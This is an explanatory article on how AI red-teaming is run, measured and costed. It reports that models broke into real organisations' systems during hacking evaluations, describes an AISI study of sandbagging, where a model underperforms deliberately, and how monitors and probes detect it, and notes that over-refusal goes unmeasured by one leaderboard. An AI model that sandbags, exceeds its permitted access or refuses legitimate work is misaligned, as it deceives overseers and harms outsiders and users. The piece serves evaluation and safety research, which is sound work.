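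In a later test, AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The difference from the earlier seven-hour result isn't evidence that safeguards had weakened, because the tests had different subjects and each figure describes a single search. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, and AISI couldn't verify the final version. A team that stopped after four hours would probably have reported no universal jailbreak in either system.

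A system can pass a short exercise when it would fail a longer one. One reason is chance. If every attempt has the same probability *p* of success, independently of the others, the probability that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.5%, the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in the 2026 competition, a team has a 61% chance of finding nothing in 100 attempts and a less than 1% chance of finding nothing in 1,000.

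Participants also learn during an exercise. Nearly every attempt may fail until someone finds an approach that works, and an exercise that ends before then will make the system look safer than its long-run average suggests. This may have happened in the 2026 competition, where successes against several models began to climb faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues think participants had probably discovered effective strategies and started to reapply them. In the 2025 competition, OpenAI's o3 joined after participants had already had weeks to practise, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it.

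Throughout the 2026 competition, successes rose roughly in line with attempts and didn't level off. Dziemian and colleagues take this to confirm that even robust models stay vulnerable under sustained attack. The trend is weaker evidence that participants kept finding new faults, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates and counted a reworded copy of an old attack as another success.

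Zou and colleagues report that most agents broke their rules in nearly all the scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts. The attempts used a selection of attacks that had already worked in the competition, where almost 2,000 people had spent a month finding them. The figure therefore shows how quickly an agent fails once good attacks are in circulation, not how much effort a new attacker needs.

The number of people matters as well as the hours. On the hardest Crucible challenge with a large sample, 311 users made 55,201 attempts, and 14 users succeeded. If ten of those 311 were picked at random, there is about a 63% chance that all ten would have failed, even though they would have made nearly 1,800 attempts between them on average. Time spent is a poor guide to thoroughness. Users who solved a challenge spent a median of 22 minutes on it and those who failed spent 42, presumably because people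 stop once they succeed.

For automated attacks, the equivalent of time is the limit on computing. In a 2026 study of AI agents' capabilities, AISI found that raising this limit changes how capable the agents appear. The limit probably affects attacking models in the same way, so a report on automated red-teaming should state how much computing the attacks used and the number of attempts.

### Access

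Participants in the 2026 competition had advantages that most real attackers lack. They could read the agent's conversation up to the point of attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Gray Swan also asked model providers to switch off any filters they normally run alongside the model. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single injected message. The overall danger could be greater, because participants had only one turn and a real attacker may be able to respond to what the agent does.

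The most complete form of access is to a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers of open-weight models publish these, and anyone can download and alter them. AISI found that basic techniques cheaply remove the training that makes such a model refuse requests, and that users can simply disable any separate monitoring. The developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. AISI's experts needed far less time to break an open-weight model than a well-defended closed one, though some closed models were about as easy to break. Testing an open-weight model only through a chat window would miss the most obvious way to misuse it, which is to remove its safeguards.

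Outside testers of closed models sometimes get access that falls between these extremes. When AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI says it gave AISI unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of its models with certain guardrails removed, its internal policy on such misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some protections during testing so that AISI could examine the others separately.

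Access to a model with some or all of its safeguards turned off helps red teams because modern safeguards come in layers. When every layer is running, a team can't tell which one stopped a failed attack or whether the others would have caught it, so a layer that does nothing can go unnoticed. A model without safeguards also gives graders something to compare with. AISI says the forbidden information its universal jailbreaks extract is about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would provide, a claim nobody could make without testing such a model. But if a team with this access finds a jailbreak in six hours, we still don't know how long an outsider would need.

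Some faults may be hard to find without access to a model's internals. One is sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse on a test than it could. AISI instructed models to do this and compared two ways of detecting it. A monitor read only the model's answers and written reasoning, while a probe used a classifier trained to recognise signs of sandbagging in the model's internal activity. On small models, the probe worked well at every level of difficulty, but the monitor became less accurate as the tasks got harder. Both methods did worse on a larger model doing a more complex task that involved using tools. One possible reason is that deliberate failures are hard for monitors to distinguish from genuine mistakes, which are more common on hard tasks.

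The small-model results favour internal access, but they come from models that AISI had instructed to sandbag. AISI found sandbagging harder to detect in models trained to imitate weaker ones, which may be closer to a real case. It had not seen any model sandbag unprompted during its tests. The results also compare two detection tools, whereas teams of people could combine tools and follow up on anything odd.

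Two competent teams got very different results when they tested GPT-5.6. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol. The security vendor Penligent, summarising OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing before launch, and developed some of them within hours. Both results may be accurate. FAR.AI ran a fixed number of attacks built from published techniques, and describes passing its tests as a minimum standard that doesn't make a model secure. AISI's experts developed attacks against unreleased versions, and OpenAI says that before launch it dealt with the specific attacks they reported. AISI expected further red-teaming to uncover similar ones.

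## Can red-team results be measured and compared?

Most red-team reports sum up their results as an attack success rate, which is a simple fraction:

attack success rate = attempts that the grader counts as successful ÷ attempts made

A red-team exercise's success rate can change a lot depending on what the organisers count as an attempt. In Gray Swan's 2026 competition, participants made 271,588 attempts and 8,648 succeeded, a rate of 3.2%. Each of these attempts was a chat, in which a participant tried an attack and saw how the agent responded. Dziemian and colleagues also count submissions, in which the participant then asked for a verdict. There were only 67,634 of these, and 12.8% succeeded. The higher rate covers only attacks that participants thought worth judging after seeing the result. Someone who compared 3.2% from one exercise with 12.8% from another, without knowing the denominators,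 could infer a fourfold difference in safety where there was none.

Organisers can also measure the share of scenarios broken instead of the share of attempts that succeed. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 17 times as vulnerable as Claude Opus 4.5 when measured by successful attempts (8.5% against 0.5%), but about three times as vulnerable when measured by scenarios broken (100% against 35%). The share of scenarios broken also rises as an exercise goes on, because each scenario needs only one success, however many attempts that takes.

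### Graders

People often disagree about whether an attack worked. In the Anthropic study of 2022, three reviewers reread 1,000 of the crowdworkers' conversations and rated each attack's success, which gave four ratings per conversation with the attacker's own. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

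Here *A* is the share of pairs of ratings that match, and *C* is the share that would match if people gave the same mix of ratings at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Ganguli and colleagues found a kappa of 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to yes or no. The highest kappa was 0.55, when they left out the attackers' own ratings.

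At a kappa of 0.49, two raters would disagree on roughly one attack in four. This estimate assumes that all raters judged attacks successful about 35% of the time, the rate at which attackers claimed success. Two raters would then agree by chance on 54.5% of attacks (0.35² + 0.65²), and a kappa of 0.49 means they would agree on about 77% overall.

Raters can agree much more when the question is narrower. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's tests, gives a kappa of 0.80, using a two-rater version of the statistic. Five members of FAR.AI's red team first labelled the same ten answers, discussed their disagreements and refined the instructions. They then judged whether an answer gave specific, usable help with a harmful request, which is easier to settle than whether an assistant said "something bad". They weren't experts in weapons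 or biology, and they checked only whether an answer was detailed enough for an expert to assess, not whether it was correct.

Software now does much of this work. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed 23 red-teaming tools, 18 of which could run tests directly on a target. Over half of those 18 used AI to score the answers, and none had an explicit way for people to score them. CSET found nothing in the tools' documentation about how reliable the scores were.

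Timm and colleagues did check their grader, a small OpenAI model called GPT-5.4 mini, against human judgments on a sample of 600 answers. The grader scored each answer on how far it complied, whether it was relevant, and how many of the expected harmful details it contained. An attack counted as a success only if the answer passed on all three. The grader's results matched the human judgments on 89% of the sample. It wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

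These figures probably overstate the grader's accuracy a little. Agreement was 86% at first. FAR.AI's staff then reread the 84 answers where the person and the grader had disagreed, and decided 18 of them in the grader's favour. They didn't reread the answers where the two had agreed, so they couldn't find any that both had got wrong. Still, the second reading was worthwhile, because people had made mistakes too. The first reading found five jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 in the sample, and the second found none.

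A grader's errors don't simply cancel out. Suppose an attack's true success rate is *a*, and the grader catches a share *t* of the real successes and wrongly counts a share *f* of the failures. On average, the measured rate will be

*t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores. In its example, attacks on both systems succeed half the time, and the grader correctly grades 80% of the answers from each. On one system, it catches 90% of the successes but wrongly counts 30% of the failures as successes, so the measured rate is 60%. On the other, it catches 76% and wrongly counts 16%, which gives 46%. Reports need to give the grader's error rates for each target separately, because its overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

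Changing the grader can even reverse a ranking of models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an older jailbreaking study in which a rule-based grader gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language model grader gave 64% and 36%.

Counting failed jailbreaks as successes distorts results most when real successes are rare. In FAR.AI's sample, the grader flagged two of the 100 answers from GPT-5.5 as successful jailbreaks, and both were errors. A reported success rate of 2% on a well-defended model may therefore reflect only grading errors.

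### Repeated attempts

If *k* independent attempts each succeed with probability *p*, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting past a safeguard, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% for 10 attempts and 99% for 500. The safeguard is therefore very likely to fail against someone who can make 500 attempts, which is easy to do with a program.

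This effect can make one attack method look better than another because it had more tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. Its researchers collected 392 answers to each harmful request with their own method, picked the one that scored as most harmful, and counted the request as a success if that answer was judged harmful. The rival method got one answer per request. Even a method that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

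They then tested repetition alone by putting 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an old model from Meta, without any jailbreak. An earlier study had reported a 31% success rate for the same requests with one try each. They got 83% with 50 tries each, at a setting that makes the model's answers more varied. The best of 17 jailbreaking methods in the earlier study had reached 88%. The two studies used different graders, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but a new method should beat plain repetition before anyone calls it an advance.

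The formula can convert between the two kinds of rate only if every request has the same chance of success. For example, two systems might each give harmful answers in 1% of single attempts. In the first, every request has a 1% chance of success, so trying each one 500 times will get a harmful answer to about 99% of them. In the second, one request in 100 always works and the others never do, so the rate is still 1% after 500 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their experiments. Across most of the settings they tried, the rate for single attempts stayed near 20%, while the rate for repeated attempts rose when the chances of success were spread over more requests.

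The number of attempts also tends to drop out when others report the results. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker from Gray Swan that measures how often attackers compromise an agent within 15 attacks. The figure was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the same numbers as plain attack success rates and leaves out the 15 attacks. A reader might then set Argon's 2.3% beside the 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 in the 2026 competition and conclude that Argon is easier to break. But at 0.5% per attempt, the chance of a success within 15 attempts is about 7%. (This doesn't show that Argon is safer either, because the attacks and scenarios were different.)

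### When every attack fails

The same formula gives the usual upper bound on the success rate when all *n* attempts in an exercise fail. At 95% confidence, the bound is the *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ equals 5%. For large *n*, this is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

The rule requires independent attempts, and red teamers rarely make them. Suppose a team writes ten attacks and rewords each one 100 times. If the wording makes no difference, the team has tried ten things, not 1,000, and the bound is about 26% instead of 0.3%. Most red teams do something like this, because good red teamers follow up on promising ideas.

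The attempts also have to be a random sample of what real attackers will try, but there is no list of future attacks to draw from. More attempts tighten the bound but don't make the sample more realistic.

In its summary of a workshop it held in December 2024, CSET concludes that red-teaming can prove that a system has a weakness but can't guarantee that it has none. CSET recommends treating results as a snapshot of what can happen under specific conditions, and warns that people often hear "we will red-team this AI model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe.

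A failed attack is some evidence that a system is secure. In its tool survey, CSET compares red-teaming to hiring people to break into a bank vault, and accepts a vault that stays locked as evidence that the security works. The strength of that evidence depends on the tools the bank gave the team. A team with lockpicks and rope can't show whether someone could persuade an employee to open the door.

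### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues, who all work for Microsoft, set two conditions for comparing success rates. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the two rates must estimate quantities worth comparing. A medical trial that compared three-year survival on the standard treatment with two-year survival on a new one would fail this condition, however many patients it enrolled. Comparing the best of 392 answers with a single answer fails it for the same reason.

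For its results to be comparable, a red team has to specify what it is estimating: what counts as a success, which harmful goals the attacks represent, and what the attacker knows and can do, including the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies are often ambiguous about how they calculated their success rates, and that the accompanying code often leaves the calculation out. These gaps usually can't be fixed afterwards unless someone kept detailed records of every attempt.

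The second condition is measurement validity, which means that the exercise measures what it is meant to measure. Both the grader and the choice of requests can undermine this. The 160 requests in the Llama test came from an earlier study, where they were meant to violate AI companies' usage policies. One of them asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judge that, of the ten requests about political activities, answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven are borderline. The earlier study reported a success rate of over 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and treated it as a failure of the safeguards, but many of the answers counted as successes may have been ordinary help.

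Few published results would fully meet these conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues present them as sufficient for a meaningful comparison, so a measurement with some bias can still rank two systems correctly if the gap between them is big enough. They also exempt red-teaming that only looks for examples of bad behaviour. A team that has found a way to extract bomb-making instructions can report it without a valid success rate.

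Testing the same system twice can make comparisons fairer. CSET suggests attacking a model with and without its safeguards, which would separate the safeguards' effect from the model's underlying behavior. In a trial jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons scores a system on ordinary tests, scores it again using publicly known jailbreaks, and reports the difference as a "Resilience Gap". The gap is informative only alongside the original score, because a system whose unsafe answers rise from 40% to 45% under attack has a smaller gap than one whose unsafe answers rise from 1% to 11%, but is much more dangerous.

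### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

The leaderboard that FAR.AI launched in July 2026 ranks models by the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak, rather than by attack success rate. The estimate assumes that the attacker tries random combinations of known techniques. It is about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, where the search found no universal jailbreak, FAR.AI estimates the cost at more than $14,200.

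The two lower prices are averages, which FAR.AI calculated by dividing what it spent on the search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also estimate what it would cost to find the first one. They imagine an attacker who tries each combination on eight harmful requests in a subject area and drops it unless at least four work. The attacker tests the survivors on about 100 requests, and stops at the first combination that works on at least 75% of them. The expected cost is roughly

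price per attempt × combinations tried before one passes × attempts per combination

with a correction for near-duplicates, since ten variants of one idea amount to one weakness. This gives $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the subject. Biology is the exception, because the search found no universal jailbreak there for either model. An attacker who skipped the short test would pay several times more.

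The $14,200 figure comes from the rule of three. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, then at most about three in 1,000 of all possible combinations are likely to work, so an attacker should expect to try at least 333. The rule fits this search better than most red-teaming because FAR.AI drew its attacks at random from a defined pool. But the pool contains over 100 million combinations, so 300,000 jailbreaks could work even at a 0.3% success rate. The $14,200 is also a lower bound on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. And since the bound is the same for both of the stronger models, it can't show which is harder to break.

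FAR.AI's headline claim of a more than hundredfold gap depends on how the imagined attacker works. Dividing $14,200 by $58 gives about 245. If the attacker skips the short test, Grok's median price across the five subjects is $925 and the lower bound stays at $14,200, so the ratio is only about 15. The true gap could be larger, because $14,200 is a minimum. The order of the models is more reliable than the size of the gap, and it stayed the same under every setting Timm and colleagues tried.

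(The launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also says that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok "across every domain we tested". The technical report contradicts this. A jailbreak counted if it was universal in one subject, and none was universal in biology.)

This measure solves several of the problems with success rates. Every model faced the same attacks and harmful requests, with the same grader and the same threshold. Random search takes the red team's skill out of the comparison, and the 75% threshold keeps a single lucky answer from counting. Outside experts reviewed half of the 360 requests, and when FAR.AI asked the target models whether the requests were harmful, they answered yes or refused to respond in practically every case. Timm and colleagues also publish the grader's error rates by model, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend, but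 the sample they checked includes only one of the four ranked models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and earlier versions of the other three.

The grader's misses may have affected the results. If it misses 23.6% of real successes, an attack that works on 90% of requests will score about 69% on average and fall short of the threshold. In biology, where it missed a third, even a perfect attack would average 67%. These averages assume that errors are spread evenly, which is unlikely, and ten expert-guided attacks did pass the threshold in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Grok 4.5 and Gemini also blocked more than 80% of plain biology requests before the model could answer, so they are probably better defended there. Still, the misses make the absence of universal jailbreaks in biology weaker evidence of safety. They are a less likely explanation for the clean results of Claude and GPT, because people who read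 200 answers from earlier versions of those models found no real jailbreaks.

The headline prices are also based on an attacker with no expertise. FAR.AI found many more universal jailbreaks on Grok and Gemini when an experienced red teamer chose the combinations of techniques. The expert's attacks worked best in the same subjects as the random ones. Timm and colleagues take this as a sign that expertise makes attacks on known weak points more effective but doesn't uncover new kinds of weakness. The test could hardly have shown otherwise, because the expert chose from the same 67 techniques.

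FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which use a target's responses to improve the next attempt, because they cost too much to run at this scale. Such attacks may matter most for the strongest models. FAR.AI also found nothing on GPT-5.5, which AISI's experts had jailbroken in six hours (before OpenAI updated its safeguards). The prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and they leave out the risk that a developer notices thousands of harmful requests and closes the account.

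FAR.AI tested only harmful requests, so a model that refused every request would come top of this leaderboard. Claude Fable 5 blocked all the harmful requests that came without a jailbreak, but the leaderboard doesn't measure how many legitimate questions from chemists or security researchers the model would also block. Scale AI's *Fortress*, another benchmark of safeguards, avoids this problem by pairing each harmful prompt with a similar harmless one and reporting how often the model wrongly refuses.

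The price doesn't measure how much harm a jailbreak could do, either. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* recounts that in June 2026, the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak that let the model search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow" and said it gave attackers no more help than other public models. After adding a system to detect such attempts, Anthropic restored access on July 1 and called for a shared industry framework for judging how serious a jailbreak is. FAR.AI tested the model two weeks later and found no jailbreaks, but its test would not have counted one that worked only on a narrow set of cyber requests.

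## What does red-teaming cost?

FAR.AI's $58 is the price of one jailbreak for an attacker who already has the tools. A red-team exercise costs far more, because the organisers also have to decide what counts as harm, check thousands of answers and write up what they find. Red-teaming can also cause harm that doesn't appear in any budget. Testers may suffer from what they read and write, and in 2026 models under test broke into the systems of organisations not involved in the tests.

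### The price of one narrow exercise

Ofcom estimates that its fictional eating-disorder exercise would take 143 person-days of staff time. The last column below converts this to dollars at $800 a day, assuming eight hours at $100 an hour, which is roughly what OpenAI reportedly paid the outside experts who tested GPT-4.

| Phase | Who does the work | Person-days | Cost at $800 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
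| Assemble the team | AI specialist, harm specialist | 10 | $8,000 |
| Set aims and scope | AI specialist, harm specialist | 12 | $9,600 |
| Develop scenarios | Both specialists, one technologist | 21 | $16,800 |
| Run the attacks | AI specialist, ten technologists | 55 | $44,000 |
| Analyse the results | Both specialists, one technologist | 30 | $24,000 |
| Write the report | Both specialists, one technologist | 15 | $12,000 |
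| Total | 12 people | 143 | $114,400 |

The conversion is rough because an expert's fee isn't the same as the cost of employing someone, and the 12 people would not all earn the same. Each $100 change in the day rate changes the total by $14,300.

The attacks take up only 38% of the time. The team spends 43 days on preparation before the attacks and 45 days on analysis and the report after them. The harm specialist works 33 days and takes no part in the attack phase. Ten technologists for five days seems generous for a phase that uses automated tools, so a team with its software already in place could probably do it for less.

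The AI specialist works in every phase, for a total of 38 days. If the phases follow one another, the exercise takes nearly eight working weeks. That is within the range for Google's red team, whose exercises typically last between six weeks and three months, according to Ofcom.

The estimate doesn't include computing costs. Ofcom says the work needs at least four A100 data-centre chips, and expects the extra cost to be minor for most services because they can use machines they already have. Small companies and independent testers may not have such machines. If a model is too large for one computer, computing costs can also rise tenfold or more.

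The table also omits the cost of repairs, because that depends on what the team finds. The omission is reasonable in an estimate of red-teaming alone, but a company that budgets only for the exercise may have no money left to fix the faults. The table has no line for supporting the testers either, although the fictional service gives them safety training.

### What real programmes have spent

In July 2024, Ofcom found that no firm had disclosed the full cost of a red-team exercise. Some had published a headcount, an hourly rate or a duration, mostly for models from 2022 and 2023 that are now outdated.

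Ganguli and colleagues give the fullest of these accounts, for Anthropic's crowdworker study. They estimate that crowdworkers' pay came to at least $60,000 and the total cost to at least ten times that, including engineers' time and the computing needed to train and run the models. With 38,961 attacks, that is at least $1.50 per attack in pay and $15 in total. Anthropic also used the attacks to train safer models, so the $600,000 covered training data as well as testing.

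OpenAI invited about 50 experts to test GPT-4, and each spent 10 to 40 hours on it. At $100 an hour, their pay would have been between $50,000 and $200,000. This excludes the cost of the OpenAI staff who recruited them, set up their access and dealt with their findings. If those costs were in the same proportion as Anthropic's, the total would have been $500,000 to $2 million, though there is no particular reason to think they were. Meta used 350 people to red-team Llama 2, about 20 of them in an internal team. Without their hours or pay, we can't estimate the cost.

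Competitions look much cheaper. Gray Swan's 2025 prize pool of $171,800 works out at about 10 cents per attempt, or roughly $3 per successful attack. Its 2026 pool of $40,000 works out at about 15 cents per attempt, or roughly $5 per successful attack.

| Exercise | What the figure covers | Amount | Per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional chatbot exercise | Staff time at $800 a day | $114,400 | $11 |
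| Anthropic, 2022 | Crowdworkers' pay | At least $60,000 | $1.50 |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Pay, engineering and computing | At least $600,000 | $15 |
| GPT-4, before its 2023 release | Experts' pay | $50,000 to $200,000 | Unknown |
| Gray Swan, 2025 | Prizes | $171,800 | $0.10 |
| Gray Swan, 2026 | Prizes | $40,000 | $0.15 |

The prizes are low partly because all the participants give their time but only the winners are paid. They also don't cover the work of building dozens of scenarios or the computing for up to 1.8 million attempts. A developer that budgeted from the prize pool alone would underestimate the total cost, as would one that budgeted only from the $60,000 in crowdworkers' pay.

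The cost per attack is a poor measure of value for money. An attack in Anthropic's study was a conversation, while most of the 10,000 prompts in the fictional exercise are machine-made variations on a smaller set. The cost per distinct fault would be more useful, but these accounts don't include enough information to calculate it.

### What makes it expensive

Expertise is the most obvious expense. OpenAI reportedly paid experts $100 an hour, five to seven times the $15 to $20 that Ofcom gives for Anthropic's crowdworkers. Software can help each expert do more by turning one good idea into hundreds of attacks, but people still have to decide what counts as eating-disorder content and notice when the team has overlooked a group of users. A red teamer interviewed for *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), a study of people who work with harmful content, doubted that software could fully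 take over because the job deals with "the bleeding edge of technology".

Grading can take longer than attacking. If one person spent a minute on each of the 10,000 answers in the fictional exercise, reading them would take 167 hours, or about 21 working days. Having a second person grade each answer would double that. One interviewee told Ofcom that red teamers often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours of reviewing. At that limit, a single reading would need nine people, or fewer people with long breaks. Audio and video take longer to grade because the grader has to listen to or watch them.

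Automation probably saves the most time here, but some of that time goes to checking the results. Ofcom's fictional team uses classifiers to sort the answers and still needs 30 person-days for analysis. FAR.AI's staff had to read 600 answers to find out how often their automated grader was wrong. Language models can also give different answers to the same question. One worker in the Zhang study runs a prompt four times to classify a list of terms and wonders how to reconcile conflicting results.

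A single exercise is also rarely enough. Ofcom recommends a new one after every major change to a model, and expects the cost to fall as a service gains experience. If a team can reuse all its preparation but has to repeat the attacks, the analysis and the report, each repeat takes 100 person-days instead of 143, based on Ofcom's table. The first exercise and three repeats would then take 443 person-days, or about $354,000 at the same rate. This is probably too high, since the technologists would work faster the second time.

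Automation makes frequent testing affordable because software can rerun old attacks for little more than the price of computing. Old attacks are good for checking that a repair still works, but a new version may also have introduced faults that nobody has looked for. Someone has to invent new attacks to find those, and that work has to be paid for again with every version.

The cost of delay is the hardest to estimate. For a large developer, $114,400 in staff time may matter much less than an eight-week delay in releasing a product. OpenAI's experts worked on GPT-4 over six months. Automation can shorten the wait. Anthropic took eight months to collect its attacks from people, whereas Ofcom's fictional team writes and runs 10,000 prompts in a phase that allots five days to each person. Automation doesn't reduce the time needed to repair faults, and may increase it by finding more of them.

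### Harm to the testers

Red teamers spend hours reading abuse, and often have to write it as well. This seemed to do little harm in Anthropic's study, where Ganguli and colleagues report that participants enjoyed the work and felt few negative emotions.

The published ratings are weaker evidence than this suggests. They come from 49 survey responses by 15 reviewers, who graded attacks that others had written. On a scale from 0 to 4, the reviewers averaged 0.31 for feeling upset and 0.24 for feeling ashamed, nervous or afraid, against 1.73 for feeling attentive. They could skip any conversation after a preview, and could ignore the survey. Anthropic had hoped to track their wellbeing over time, but it sent the survey by hand and the responses were sporadic. The ratings therefore don't measure lasting effects, or any effects on the crowdworkers who wrote the attacks.

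Zhang and colleagues found more serious problems. In the summer of 2023, they surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI systems, and interviewed 22. Participants described poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness to danger long after they had seen the material. Some described moral injury, the guilt and shame that can follow when people act against their own values. One participant had to read white supremacist blogs to learn how their authors talk, then share that language with the team. Success at red-teaming could make people feel worse about themselves, because it meant they had made a model produce something vile.

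The survey can't show how common these problems are among red teamers, because only nine of the 67 respondents did any red-teaming and only four did nothing else. Across the whole group, sleep averaged between "fair" and "good", and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. Sleep was worse for people who spent more hours a week on the material (correlation 0.36) and for those who worked longer without a break (0.43). Red teamers had less exposure by both measures, with medians of 15 hours a week and 1.5 hours at a stretch. Most of the full sample spent 30 to 40 hours a week on such content.

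Recruitment may also have distorted the results. Zhang and colleagues found participants through technology companies, their contractors and personal referrals, so they probably missed people who had quit because of the strain, but people with bad experiences may have been keener to take part. The study had no comparison group, and nobody measured the participants' sleep before they started the job.

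Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that red-teaming carries a distinct risk because testers help create the harmful material, whereas moderators only look at it. They draw on research about other people who take an active part in distressing events. For example, American veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than other veterans, even after researchers adjusted for how much violence the veterans had seen.

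Attacking a chatbot may be stressful even if it hurts no one. Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a learner they knew was simulated. The participants still showed physical signs of stress, though less when the learner communicated only by text, as is usual in red-teaming. The experiment doesn't show that the stress lasts.

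The 2025 paper's evidence of lasting harm to red teamers comes mainly from the *AURA* interviews and press accounts, so the paper adds more explanation than evidence. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (December 2024) noted that little empirical research existed on the psychological effects of the work. The risk is credible enough to justify precautions, but nobody yet knows how many red teamers suffer lasting harm.

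### Protecting the testers

Anthropic warned its workers about the material, encouraged them to take breaks and let them avoid subjects they found upsetting. It gave the reviewers a shared chat channel and paid them for their time, because specialists had advised that quotas add to the stress. However, it paid most of the attackers per set of conversations. In Snap's bounty programme, a filter blurred explicit images until the tester chose to see them.

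Pendse and colleagues borrow further protections from other professions. After playing a disturbing character, actors "de-role" with a routine that separates them from the part. Red teamers could similarly use a separate account and persona for attacks, then talk with colleagues about how it felt to play the attacker. Conflict photographers treat upsetting images like radiation, which does more damage as the dose increases, and learn to spot their own early signs of strain. Social workers benefit from a varied caseload, so managers could rotate red teamers between subjects.

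Other proposals would change the terms of employment. Many red teamers work on contracts without health benefits and have signed confidentiality agreements that discourage them from talking about the job. Pendse and colleagues suggest counsellors independent of the employer, paid peer supporters with red-teaming experience, and a professional body that could bargain for time to recover. They also want companies to tell red teamers which safety features resulted from their work.

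The evidence that any of this works comes mostly from content moderators. In one study that Pendse and colleagues cite, moderators who talked to their colleagues were less distressed, as were those with access to mental health services. Those who used the services were not significantly less distressed, but people who seek help are likely to be the most distressed to begin with. That could hide a real benefit, so the result isn't a good reason to drop the services. The evidence for peer support is a little stronger, though people who are coping well may also find it easier to talk.

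Participants in the Zhang study rated the usefulness of protections on a five-point scale. Control over the speed of audio and video was the best-rated tool, and disconnecting from work was the best-rated way of coping. Both scored 4.1. Professional support scored 3.9. All participants had access to it, but only five of the nine red teamers had used it. These ratings are opinions about what helps, and nobody tested whether people who used a tool slept better.

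Some of the moderators' methods also don't suit red-teaming. Muting a video helps a moderator, but a red teamer testing a voice assistant has to listen to it. A ready-made list of prompts may suit red teamers better. One found it reassuring to send attacks that someone else had written, because the ideas weren't their own. Automation could have the same effect on a larger scale, but Pendse and colleagues warn that if software takes over the routine attacks, people may be left with the strangest and most disturbing ones.

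Most protections cost money. If managers limit each person's exposure, the team needs more people or more weeks to carry out the same number of attacks. Pendse and colleagues argue that some of the expense would pay for itself, since stress can make people less creative and red-teaming depends on creativity. They present this as a question for future research, and it would be fairly easy to study.

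### Harm to outsiders

Some tests create risks for people who never agreed to take part. To test whether a model can hack into computers, developers and their contractors give it a practice target, usually with the model's safeguards turned off. If the practice network is connected to the internet, the model can attack real organisations.

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three such cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Each was working on a "capture the flag" exercise, a standard hacking test, run with an outside company, Irregular. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the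 test environment online.

Irregular tests models for several leading developers. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during tests with the company. In one scenario, Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched the address of a real website. Irregular said that there had been no "sandbox escape", meaning that no model had broken out of a sealed environment, and that no issues remained open. It has since cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them.

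Irregular's distinction is correct, but it makes the mistake look more basic, since the models didn't have to break out of anything. Because three developers relied on the same contractor, a weakness in its procedures could affect all of them, but they still share the responsibility. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) that it had "largely" relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but otherwise mostly reviewed a sample of the records afterwards.

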